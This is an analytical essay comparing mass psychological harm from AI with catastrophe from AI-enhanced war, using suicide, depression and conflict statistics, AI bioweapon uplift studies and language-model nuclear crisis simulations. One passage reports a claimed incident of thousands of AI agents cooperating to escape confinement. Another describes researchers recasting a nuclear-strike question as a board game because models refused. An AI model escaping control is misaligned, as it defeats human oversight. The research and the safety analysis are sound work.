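# Mass emotional harm from advanced AI compared with catastrophe from technological warfare

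## What is being compared, and in what units

Advanced artificial intelligence could harm people on a very large scale in war, where it can help an army choose targets, fly drones without a pilot, break into computer networks or design a pathogen. It could also cause mass emotional harm without an enemy. People may lose their work and with it the sense that anyone needs them, rely on chatbots for company until they have little else, or sink into delusion or despair. If this happens to enough people, it damages whole societies. Some writers on AI risk think AI is more likely to ruin people in this way than through weapons, while others think war remains by far the larger danger.

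Mass emotional harm is lasting psychological damage to a large part of a population, such as depression, despair, dependence, delusion or loss of purpose. Technological warfare is war fought with advanced technology or made deadlier by it. It covers nuclear, biological and cyber weapons, as well as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Emotional harm kills mainly through suicide, drugs and alcohol, but most people in despair don't die of it, so a count of deaths misses most of the damage.

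Safety engineers have run into the same difficulty. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) observe that their field has concentrated for decades on physical harm, partly because it is easier to see and measure. When engineers did study the mind, they usually did so to prevent physical harm. A cluttered cockpit display, for example, mattered because an overloaded pilot might crash. Fearnley and colleagues want AI risk assessments to count psychological harm in its own right. They leave out systemic harm, the damage done to communities and institutions, because they think existing methods of risk assessment can't handle it. Their distinction helps define "loss of purpose". If the decline of a profession leaves one of its members seeing no point in getting up, that person has suffered emotional harm, but the decline itself is systemic harm.

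### Where one danger stops and the other starts

Suppose a refugee escapes a bombed city and dies by suicide a year later. Health statisticians would record a suicide. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) defines suicide as "deliberate bodily damage inflicted on oneself resulting in death or injury", without reference to the reason. The standard tally of conflict deaths, from Uppsala University's Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), covers only people killed directly by organised violence. It would exclude the refugee, as it excludes people who starve or fall ill because a war has wrecked farms and hospitals.

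So the official figures count the refugee's suicide as a death from despair. Anyone deciding which danger to work on would probably want to count it as a war death, since peace would have saved the refugee. Sorting deaths by cause therefore suits this comparison better than sorting them by act. Under that rule, a suicide that would not have happened without the war counts as a war death. But nobody can observe the life the refugee would have led in peacetime, and every published count sorts by act. The comparison has to start from those counts, even though the dispute is about causes.

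Propaganda is harder to classify. A government at war might flood the enemy's phones with machine-written messages meant to persuade soldiers and their families that everything is lost. This counts as technological warfare, even if despair is the only injury, because an enemy is using advanced technology in a war. The Uppsala total would not change, and any suicides the messages caused would appear in the health statistics. If the same government ran the same campaign in peacetime, it would count as mass emotional harm, though a hostile government caused it. This boundary is a convention, and a reader could reasonably draw it elsewhere, as long as they don't count the same victim in both categories.

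Counts of depression also include some cases caused by war. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) uses the death rate from "war and shocks" as one input to its estimate of how many people have major depression, and the published total does not separate out the cases caused by war. (GBD is the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide account of death and illness led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, or IHME, in Seattle.)

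### The yearly counts

The World Health Organization (WHO) puts suicides at 727,000 in 2021, which was 1.1 percent of all deaths that year, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. This is WHO's latest figure, and its 2026 campaign page, *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026*, uses it. IHME's *Suicide and self-harm* gives a slightly higher total of 746,000 for 2023, but the year appears to be a mistake. The same page splits the deaths of 2021 into 519,000 men and 227,000 women, which add up to 746,000. The study behind the page, by Weaver and colleagues, also gives 746,000 for 2021, with a range of 692,000 to 800,000. WHO's figure falls within that range, so the two estimates for 2021 are consistent.

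Both totals depend heavily on estimates. WHO made estimates for 183 member states, but only 86 of them have death registration good enough to use directly. Even good registers need interpreting. Weaver and colleagues found about 304,000 registered deaths for 2015 that officials had recorded as suicides, and added another 75,000, mostly from deaths whose intent officials had left undetermined. Their count excludes assisted suicide and euthanasia. Deaths from drugs and alcohol, which are also part of self-destruction, are mostly recorded under other categories.

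About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, the latest year available, by Uppsala University's count. The German broadcaster DW lists three categories within this total. One-sided violence against civilians killed around 76,500 people, and fighting between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, killed around 14,500. The remaining 153,600 or so died in conflicts involving at least one state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Uppsala University ranks 2025 as the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

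The count of violent deaths covers more than technological warfare. It includes cartel shootings and the massacres at El Fasher in Sudan, and it does not separate deaths by weapon. The suicide figure is just as broad because it includes every suicide, whatever the cause, and people took their own lives in large numbers long before chatbots existed. Either danger would add deaths beyond such figures. "Excess suicides" means those above the number expected if earlier rates had continued.

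The number of people with depression is the nearest thing to a running count of emotional harm. WHO estimates that depression affected 332 million people in 2021. For 2023, the GBD collaborators estimate that 236 million people had major depressive disorder and 89.3 million had dysthymia, a milder and longer-lasting form. Together that is about 325 million, ignoring any overlap. These figures cover people who have the condition at a given moment, whereas figures for suicides and conflict deaths are yearly totals. As a rough comparison, WHO's figures for 2021 imply that about 450 people were living with depression for every person who died by suicide that year.

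The depression count does not accurately measure lasting damage. WHO describes a depressive episode as lasting at least two weeks, so the count includes people who will soon recover. It also leaves out people who depend on a machine for company, or who feel useless, but do not meet the criteria for a disorder.

Suicide rates also can't stand in for misery in general. The GBD collaborators estimate that the rate of major depression rose by about 24 percent between 2019 and 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, and has stayed near that level since. But the global suicide rate hardly changed, from 9.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 8.9 in 2021, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). The depression estimate should be treated with some caution because it uses COVID-19 death rates as an input and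 so is partly a product of the model. If it is even roughly right, though, tens of millions more people became depressed without any visible effect on the suicide rate, which is the measure people usually watch.

The comparison also depends on how statisticians classify deaths. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) accounts count suicide as an injury, and anorexia nervosa is the only mental disorder they accept as an underlying cause of death. They therefore attribute 237 deaths to mental disorders in 2023, a year in which 1.17 billion people were living with one.

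### Base rates, heavy tails and thresholds

A base rate is how often something has happened so far, used as a starting point for a forecast. It works well for suicide because the rate changes slowly. Someone who knew only that the rate was about 9 per 100,000 in 2019 would have guessed 9 for 2021 and been almost exactly right. The change is larger over longer periods, and Weaver and colleagues find that the rate fell from 14.9 in 1990 to 9.0 in 2021. They estimate the rate with a statistical tool meant for causes of death with "continuous, predictable mortality".

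Past rates are a much less reliable guide to deaths in war. Conflict deaths rose 31 percent in a year, from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025, according to *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), a report by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB. Deaths from one-sided violence grew more than fivefold, mainly because of killings in a single city, El Fasher. A forecast that used 2024 as the base rate would have been far too low. For both dangers, the past record is also limited because it mostly comes from years before advanced AI existed.

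A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, huge events account for much of the total loss. For example, if war killed 100,000 people a year for 99 years and 50 million in the hundredth, the average would be about 600,000 deaths a year, and the worst year would account for more than four fifths of all deaths. Someone with records for only fifty of those years, picked at random, would have an even chance of missing the worst year and estimating the yearly toll at 100,000, a sixth of the true average. A calm record is therefore weak evidence of safety when the tail is heavy.

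A catastrophe threshold is the loss at which an outcome counts as catastrophic. It ranges across studies from one million deaths, the figure in one survey of experts, to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which is now more than 800 million people. An event that killed 500 million people would therefore count as a catastrophe under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

A threshold also needs a time limit and a baseline. Almost everyone who speaks of a coming catastrophe means deaths beyond those already expected, within some stated period. Without those limits, ordinary suicides would pass a threshold of one million in under seventeen months, at WHO's figure of 727,000 a year. Even with them, a threshold in deaths leaves out much emotional harm. A billion people could lose all sense of purpose without adding to the count, provided none of them died early.

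### Four questions inside "larger danger"

Risk, as Fearnley and colleagues note, usually means a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. "Larger danger" runs the two together, and it leaves open what sort of severity the speaker has in mind. There are at least four separate questions in the phrase:

- Which kills more people now?
- Which is likelier to cross a catastrophe threshold?
- Which causes more suffering?
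- Which could end humanity's future?

The yearly counts are direct evidence only about which kills more people now. Suicides in 2021 outnumbered deaths in organised violence in 2025 by about three to one. Including people who die of hunger and disease in war zones would narrow the gap, while including deaths from drugs and alcohol would widen it. AI need not have played a part in any of these deaths, so the ratio provides a baseline but little evidence about what AI will do.

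Whether a danger will cross a threshold depends on how probable its most extreme outcomes are, so a danger with a modest yearly toll can still be the more likely one to cause a catastrophe. Comparing suffering requires a way to weigh a death against years of misery. The usual units are the DALY, a year of healthy life lost to death or illness, and the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Harm to humanity's future is a separate question. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would pass the strictest threshold, but the survivors would have a very good chance of rebuilding. Only extinction or a collapse from which people never recover would end that future.

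A doctor who has worked in both a psychiatric ward and a field hospital could honestly name either despair or war as the larger danger, depending on the measure. She thinks despair kills more people today, because she knows the yearly counts. But she thinks war is more likely to kill an extra ten million people within a year, because a war can escalate in days and she has never seen the suicide rate rise that way. She believes despair causes more suffering, because she has met far more patients who lost a decade to depression than patients with wounds. She considers human extinction very unlikely either way, but she can imagine an engineered pandemic causing it and can't imagine sadness doing so. She may be wrong about any of these, but her answers don't conflict, because each is about a different kind of harm or risk.

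## The argument that despair is the larger danger

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier gave this view its best-known wording. In March 2023, he told the *Guardian* he feared that people would use technology to "become mutually unintelligible", lose the understanding and self-interest they need to survive, and "die through insanity, essentially". He did not expect AI to take over the world. In *Will AI make us crazy?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stover (2023) interprets Lanier's remark to mean that people who leave their thinking and writing to chatbots may end up unable to understand one another.

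Lanier uses "insanity" loosely, not as a medical term. In an UnHerd interview the same year, he said that social media algorithms had made people slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, which was enough to alter politics and mental health. He thinks newer AI could do the same on a larger scale, until "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He doesn't explain what would finally kill everyone. It could be a war that confused people blundered into, in which case despair and war would not be separate dangers. He thinks people can avoid this fate if they treat AI as a collaboration among the humans whose work it draws on. He was still making that case in mid-2026, according to Boran's *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (2026).

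The idea is older than chatbots. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a book about television, Neil Postman contrasted George Orwell's fear of a state that rules by pain with Aldous Huxley's fear of a population kept quiet by pleasure, and thought Huxley was closer to the truth. In a 2006 essay on why astronomers hear nothing from other civilisations, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that intelligent species learn to make substitutes for what they evolved to want, such as games in place of achievement, and then lose interest in exploring space or raising children.

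### An argument from the brain

A 2023 essay written for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, tries to explain why technology would have this effect. It starts from negativity bias, the tendency of bad experiences to affect people more deeply than good ones, which helped early humans avoid danger. Recommendation algorithms learn from whatever holds people's attention. Upsetting material holds it well, so the algorithms show more of it and then learn from people's reactions. According to the essay, more advanced AI would strengthen this loop because it could tailor a whole world to one person.

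They also argue that if machines take over most purposeful work, people's minds will wander more, and depression and anxiety will soar. Concentrating on a task lowers activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is more active during daydreaming. People with depression and anxiety show more of this activity.

The essay uses the "triune brain", a model that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s, to link kinds of stress to kinds of damage. The model divides the brain into a reptilian core for survival, an early-mammal layer for emotion and a recent layer for reason. On this account, a social threat sets off fear in the middle layer, while losing one's role in society leaves the newest layer distracted. Neuroscientists no longer accept the model. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen, 2020)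 explains that evolution did not stack new layers on old ones. Fish and reptiles have the same basic brain regions as mammals, and evolution modified them differently in each lineage.

Losing the model does limited damage to the essay, because the feedback loop between people and algorithms doesn't depend on it. The prediction about idle minds has a separate weakness, which is that rumination among depressed people doesn't show that spare time causes depression. Plenty of daydreaming is pleasant, and some of it is useful.

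### Who else holds the view, and how firmly

In 2024, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the worst outcomes of AI into three kinds (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). In existential risk everyone is dead, in suffering risk everyone wishes they were dead, and in "ikigai risk" people are safe but have lost their meaning. Ikigai is Japanese for a reason to live. Ziesche and Yampolskiy brought the word into AI ethics in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*. Their later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, separates the feeling that life is worth living from the activities that produce it, which AI threatens.

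Yampolskiy does not think despair is the larger danger. He considers extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses all humans. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called a future in which people live on while machines do the work "one of the best outcomes". He compared its inhabitants to retirees, who can socialise and go fishing, and doubted that they would be bored. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a twenty-year-old in that future could not look back, as most retirees can, on decades of work that somebody wanted done.

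Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, is more concerned with what people lose while they still have jobs. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), he argues that people get worse at making judgements when algorithms decide whom to hire or what to watch. He adds that recommendation engines take away happy accidents, and that students will learn less critical thinking if chatbots put an end to writing assignments. He expects humanity to survive but be "diminished".

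Eisikovits argued partly that AI could not come close to doing the damage of a pandemic or a nuclear weapon, because it could only carry out specific tasks. That claim is now badly out of date. By September 2026, Yampolskiy was describing an incident in which thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to break out of their confinement. Eisikovits may still be right about judgement and chance, but he can no longer show that they are the larger concern by dismissing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

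Nell Watson, an AI ethics researcher, fears deliberate attacks on people's minds. According to TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, she warns that AI could automate the methods of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which covertly broke people by isolating them, ruining their reputations and making them doubt their own minds. She wants a new field of "psychosecurity" to protect minds as cybersecurity protects computers. An earlier paper, *Psychological and Psychosocial Consequences of Super Disruptive A.I* (Luxton and Watson, 2023), treated lost trust, overreliance on machines and job displacement as public health problems.

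None of these people compares emotional harm with a war that AI has made deadlier, so none of them quite makes the claim this argument needs. Lanier and, for the most part, Eisikovits contrast slow decline with a takeover by machines. Yampolskiy puts extinction first. Watson thinks most risk frameworks miss psychological attack, but that doesn't make it the largest risk.

### The case in six premises

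A defender of the view has to assemble the strongest version from their separate remarks. It might go like this:

1. Nearly everyone comes into contact with the danger. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, as Stover notes, and more than a billion people now use AI. Most people never go near a battlefield.
2. The harm has begun. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), points to many reports of delusional beliefs among people who talk to AI.
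3. Nobody has to intend it. In a 2025 essay on AI lovers, which NextDraft's *Can’t AI Me Love* quotes, Lanier puts the tech world's flaws down to "amnesia and myopia" more than ill will. Even an accidental war needs people who have built weapons and aimed them.
4. Companies profit from it. A business that sells attention or subscriptions gains when people come back more often, including those who come back because they can't stop.
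5. Nothing like deterrence holds it back. A government that fires a missile expects missiles in return, whereas a company whose product makes its users a little lonelier expects nothing of the kind.
6. People may not notice the damage until it is hard to undo. Someone whose judgement has faded through disuse is badly placed to see that it has gone.

If all six are true, the defender concludes, AI is more likely to ruin people through their own minds than through weapons.

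Some of the premises are firmer than others. The number of people who come into contact with a technology is a poor measure of its danger, since AI's billion users include people who only ask for recipes, and a nuclear war would harm people who live nowhere near a battlefield. Commercial incentives don't clearly separate the two dangers either, because arms manufacturers profit from war. The dangers do differ in how easily companies can experiment. A participant in the discussion under *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* observes that an unscrupulous company can already tune its system directly on its own users. Outside evaluators can't test on a comparable group, so the company may learn how to hook people well before anyone else finds out that it has done so.

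Deterrence does restrain war, but it mainly prevents attacks on powerful states, and it did not stop 2025 from becoming one of the bloodiest years in decades. Emotional harm has other restraints, such as laws, lawsuits and parents. These may be weak when the people at risk, unlike most civilians in wartime, don't want protection. Stover recounts how the US senator Chris Murphy told a group of teenagers about his bill to stop social media companies from using algorithms to push content at them. The teenagers defended the algorithms as essential to their lives.

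Lanier gives a good reason to take unnoticed damage seriously. In the Turing test, a computer passes if a human judge can't tell its answers from a person's. He points out that a machine could pass because it had become cleverer or because the judge had become stupider, and the result would look the same either way. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* adds a psychological reason. Much human judgement relies on quick, automatic responses to cues, and the designers of digital products increasingly choose those cues.

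### How the harm would come about

Loss of purpose starts when a machine does someone's work better and far more cheaply. An illustrator who loses her commissions this way can still draw in her spare time, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy think people in her position will find it frustrating to be so badly outclassed. If the same thing happens in every occupation within one generation, the prospect Yampolskiy described in 2024, nobody will have time to work out another way to live.

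The evidence so far covers only the early steps. Andrew Pery, who works on AI ethics at the automation company Abbyy, told TechTarget that AI is replacing the junior roles where people learn to become experts. A 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, cited in the same article, found signs of slower hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no significant rise in overall unemployment.

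Lex Fridman, who interviewed Yampolskiy in 2024, replied with the example of chess. People still hold tournaments, although machines have outplayed the best humans for decades. But much of the meaning of work comes from being needed, and nobody needs the result of a chess game. One ikigai questionnaire measures whether people think something or someone needs their existence. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest that doctors could treat simulated patients and teachers could teach simulated pupils. A doctor who knew her patients were simulated might enjoy her days without feeling needed.

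Nobody has yet measured how many people AI has deprived of an ikigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose the suicide rate, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, a Japanese term for people who withdraw from society, as possible indicators. Figures for self-destruction would not include *hikikomori* who stay alive.

Emotional dependence begins with relief, when a distressed man with nobody to talk to finds that a chatbot answers at any hour and never loses patience. He returns, the system adapts to what comforts him, and friends who are busy or cross begin to seem like hard work. Stover describes a 2022 study by Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina, who examined interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika. They found that people in distress who lacked human company could become attached to the chatbot if it seemed to offer support and security. Fourteen interviews are enough to show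 that this happens, but it takes larger studies of chatbots' effects to show how often it happens and whether it leaves people worse off. Lanier leaves the matter open, asking in a line that Longreads quotes whether people should regard bot lovers as "training grounds for healthy relationships or as nihilistic traps".

Loneliness could spread to people who never use a companion app, since anyone who withdraws leaves friends with one fewer person to call. The effective altruists' essay cites the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys preferred a soft cloth "mother" to a wire one that gave milk, to suggest that people may choose simulated friends who look and behave exactly as they wish. Harlow showed that an infant will take comfort from a substitute, but his monkeys had no real mother to go to, while most adults with a chatbot still have other people around them.

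AI may also make people feel less lonely. In *Losing Loneliness* (The New Yorker, 2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom recalls a paper in which he and three colleagues argued that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people. A housebound widower could well be happier with it. But if loneliness drives people to seek each other out, a product that removes it also removes that motive. People could then report less loneliness in surveys while seeing less and less of one another.

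Shared reality breaks down when people no longer have the same facts to argue about. In Stover's account, chatbots state errors confidently, their answers begin to crowd out human writing, and people can no longer tell fake videos from real ones. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that audiences may stop believing any source, and that some adversaries want this to happen. Lanier's fear is easiest to picture here, although he also sees a possible remedy. He suggested to UnHerd that two friends who disagree could ask a chatbot to combine their essays in a dozen ways, and might discover options that neither had considered.

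Watson writes about deliberate manipulation. The Stasi needed officers to study each victim and plan the rumours, which limited how many people it could break. AI agents could do that work for thousands of targets at once, using the profiles that recommendation systems already build. Some of the necessary capabilities exist. Steinhardt reports that leading models are now as persuasive as humans on political issues, and that extra training makes them more so. heise online's *AI swarm attacks* covers a warning in the journal *Science* about fleets of AI personas, each with a consistent identity and a memory, that coordinate to fake a consensus. Watson describes what someone could do with such tools, but this is not evidence that anyone has used them to break people in large numbers.

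Manipulation also fits the case for despair less well than the other routes do. It is intentional, and a government that tried it on a rival would have to consider retaliation, so the premises about intention and deterrence add little support here.

People who prefer artificial partners may have fewer children, so the population could shrink even if everyone were content. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to about eight million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. In theory, this decline is the only way attachment to machines could end humanity without a war or a wave of suicides.

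It is also slow enough for people to respond. Birth rates were falling for decades before companion chatbots existed, which will make any effect of AI hard to isolate. Miller saw a further difficulty with his own theory, because people who resist the temptation have more children, and if those children take after their parents, each generation will contain a larger share of people who resist.

### From widespread harm to the larger danger

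Even if all six premises are true, they show only that emotional harm is likely, widespread and poorly controlled, not how severe it would be. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, conflates the likelihood of harm with its severity. He told TechTarget that this "possible existential AI risk" is "100% real" because AI content already distracts people from important issues and AI marketing already sells them things that are bad for them. The harm he describes is certainly real, but the certainty of a mild harm is not evidence that AI will cause an existential one.

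Fridman made a similar mistake in his conversation with Yampolskiy. He said that most undesirable futures don't involve death and instead resemble Huxley's *Brave New World* or life in a zoo. Even if that is true of the futures people can imagine, their number doesn't show how probable they are. A hundred ways for life to lose its meaning could together be less likely than a single way for a nuclear war to start.

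In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, the historian Yuval Noah Harari counts 800,000 suicides in 2012 and 620,000 deaths from human violence, 120,000 of them from war and 500,000 from crime. Diabetes killed 1.5 million people that year, and he concludes that sugar has become more dangerous than gunpowder. By his figures, suicide killed nearly seven times as many people as war.

The ratio is a fair guide to which kills more people in an ordinary year, but a very poor guide to the worst year. Someone who made the same comparison in 1910, four years before the First World War, would probably have reached the same conclusion. The ratio is unstable even in ordinary years. On the latest counts it is closer to three to one, though the categories don't quite match Harari's. Anyone who expects AI to cause a sudden jump in suicides needs a reason beyond the yearly figures.

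Two of the premises are also in tension. If the harm has already begun and researchers are documenting it, people are noticing it and may act before it becomes severe. A defender can reply that people notice only the dramatic cases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* observes that public debate has concentrated on the most visible harms, such as compulsive use and cases linked to suicide. A slow decline in judgement produces no such cases, but it also produces very little evidence, so the defender is asking others to worry most about the part of the harm that nobody has measured.

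Despair would be on a level with the worst wars if it were permanent. Habits can trap people. A teenager who quits an app on her own loses touch with friends who still use it, even if all of them would be happier without it. But groups sometimes give things up together, and children don't inherit the loss of a skill as they would a genetic defect. A child whose parents never write can still learn to write. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody is left who can teach her or who sees any reason to.

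## The argument that war is the larger danger

War has already caused harm on a massive scale, while mass emotional harm from AI is still a prediction. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, put the death toll of the Second World War at about 73 million, or 3 percent of everyone then alive. Someone who argues that war is the larger danger must also argue that AI makes another war on that scale more likely or more deadly.

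*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sets out most of the ways this could happen. It doesn't rank war above despair, and it also warns of mass unemployment and dependence on AI. As with the argument for despair, the claim that war is the larger danger has to come from combining several people's arguments.

### How AI could start a war or make it worse

Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers die. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would weaken this restraint, since a leader could attack without risking troops. Remote-controlled drones already reduce the risk to troops, but each needs an operator and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Drones that find their own targets need neither, so an army could send out far more of them.

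In 2023, people who saw war as the larger danger could cite only a few cases, such as a drone that may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without human oversight. Drones have since become common in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both armies fly some with software that can stay on a target for the last part of the flight after jamming has cut the link. A person has usually picked the target, so most of these drones aren't fully autonomous. Drones haven't kept soldiers out of danger either, and the war was still killing people in large numbers in 2025.

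The attack on Iran in June 2025 looks more like what the argument predicts. Israel started it and the United States joined, but neither sent in an army. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that the 12-day war helped to normalise "preventive" force and ended continuous international monitoring of Iran's nuclear sites. Autonomous weapons did not make the attack possible, so it is at most weak evidence of how leaders behave when few of their own people are at risk.

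Small wars sometimes grow, so a government that starts more of them runs a greater risk of a large one. That risk remains even though wars that cost less to fight might also kill fewer people, as when two fleets of drones fight over a border and nobody dies.

Automation also leaves people less time to stop a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it on, although his orders were to treat it as an attack. An automated system designed to retaliate on warning would have launched a counterattack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the danger of such a "flash war" to the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped out a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but the deaths in a war would be permanent.

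Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine such a war between states in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Leaders who want to look tough write stricter and stricter "red lines" into the drone fleets that guard their borders. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically, which crosses another line. Any leader who loosens the rules looks weak at home. Their story ends in a global war that kills almost everyone.

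They present this as a possibility to avoid, and it requires governments to give up nearly all control over their forces. A milder version would require only that border drones start a clash by mistake and that human leaders fail to contain it, as they have failed with clashes that humans started.

Nuclear weapons have some protection against automation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. This promise covers the final decision, but AI can influence what comes before it. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning, and her staff might ask a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to summarise the intelligence and draft four options. She would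 still make the decision, but she would be choosing from a list largely written by software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes the barriers to building AI into nuclear command systems as much lower than before.

Cyberattacks could lead to war because the victim may not know whom to blame. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. Few groups outside governments could have done it, which narrowed the list of suspects. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will spread the skill and help attackers hide, so that a victim hits back at the wrong country. Since their paper came out, AI models have become far better at breaking into networks, which strengthens the concern that the skill will spread. But hitting back at the wrong country over a cyberattack has no clear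 precedent, and governments that suffer a serious one have usually taken time to investigate it.

### Biological weapons

With a biological weapon, a few people might do as much harm as an army. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they think AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude. Some people would want to use such a skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

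The evidence since 2023 differs depending on whether researchers test AI on paper or in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which most participants didn't expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

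However, a laboratory trial found no benefit from language models. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus, and let a randomly chosen group use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of this group completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from the summer of 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

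The two studies also show how tentative such expert estimates are. According to the forecasts in the first study, the risk should have risen to 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test. But when Parry and colleagues asked another panel a very similar question some months later, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after the panel learned the results of the trial. Although the panels were made up of different people, it seems likely that people overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds.

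GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the expected deaths from AI-assisted attacks. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

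Safeguards could remove much of the added risk. The experts in the first study put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Parry and colleagues count both terrorist attacks with pathogens and accidental laboratory leaks as "human-caused". A terrorist attack belongs under war because an enemy is using an advanced weapon. An accidental leak from a vaccine laboratory involves no enemy, so including it makes the argument that war is the larger danger look stronger than it is.

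### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study what language models would recommend in a crisis. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make military and foreign policy decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

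Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate the accidents of real crises.

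In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a time limit.

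Jensen and colleagues got much less aggressive answers. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios as multiple-choice questions and had each model advise real countries. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them in under 2 percent.

Part of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of 16-turn games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. Payne's games had winners, and in some scenarios he told the models that their opportunity might never come again.

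The design of a third experiment strongly favored a recommendation to launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one country has nuclear weapons, its enemy can't retaliate, and launching always wins the game. The researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. A recommendation to launch is therefore mainly evidence that the model understood the rules.

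None of this predicts what a real government would do. Presidents have allies, generals and families, and Payne notes that fear of nuclear war probably restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with those of their models. An earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it left out nuclear weapons.

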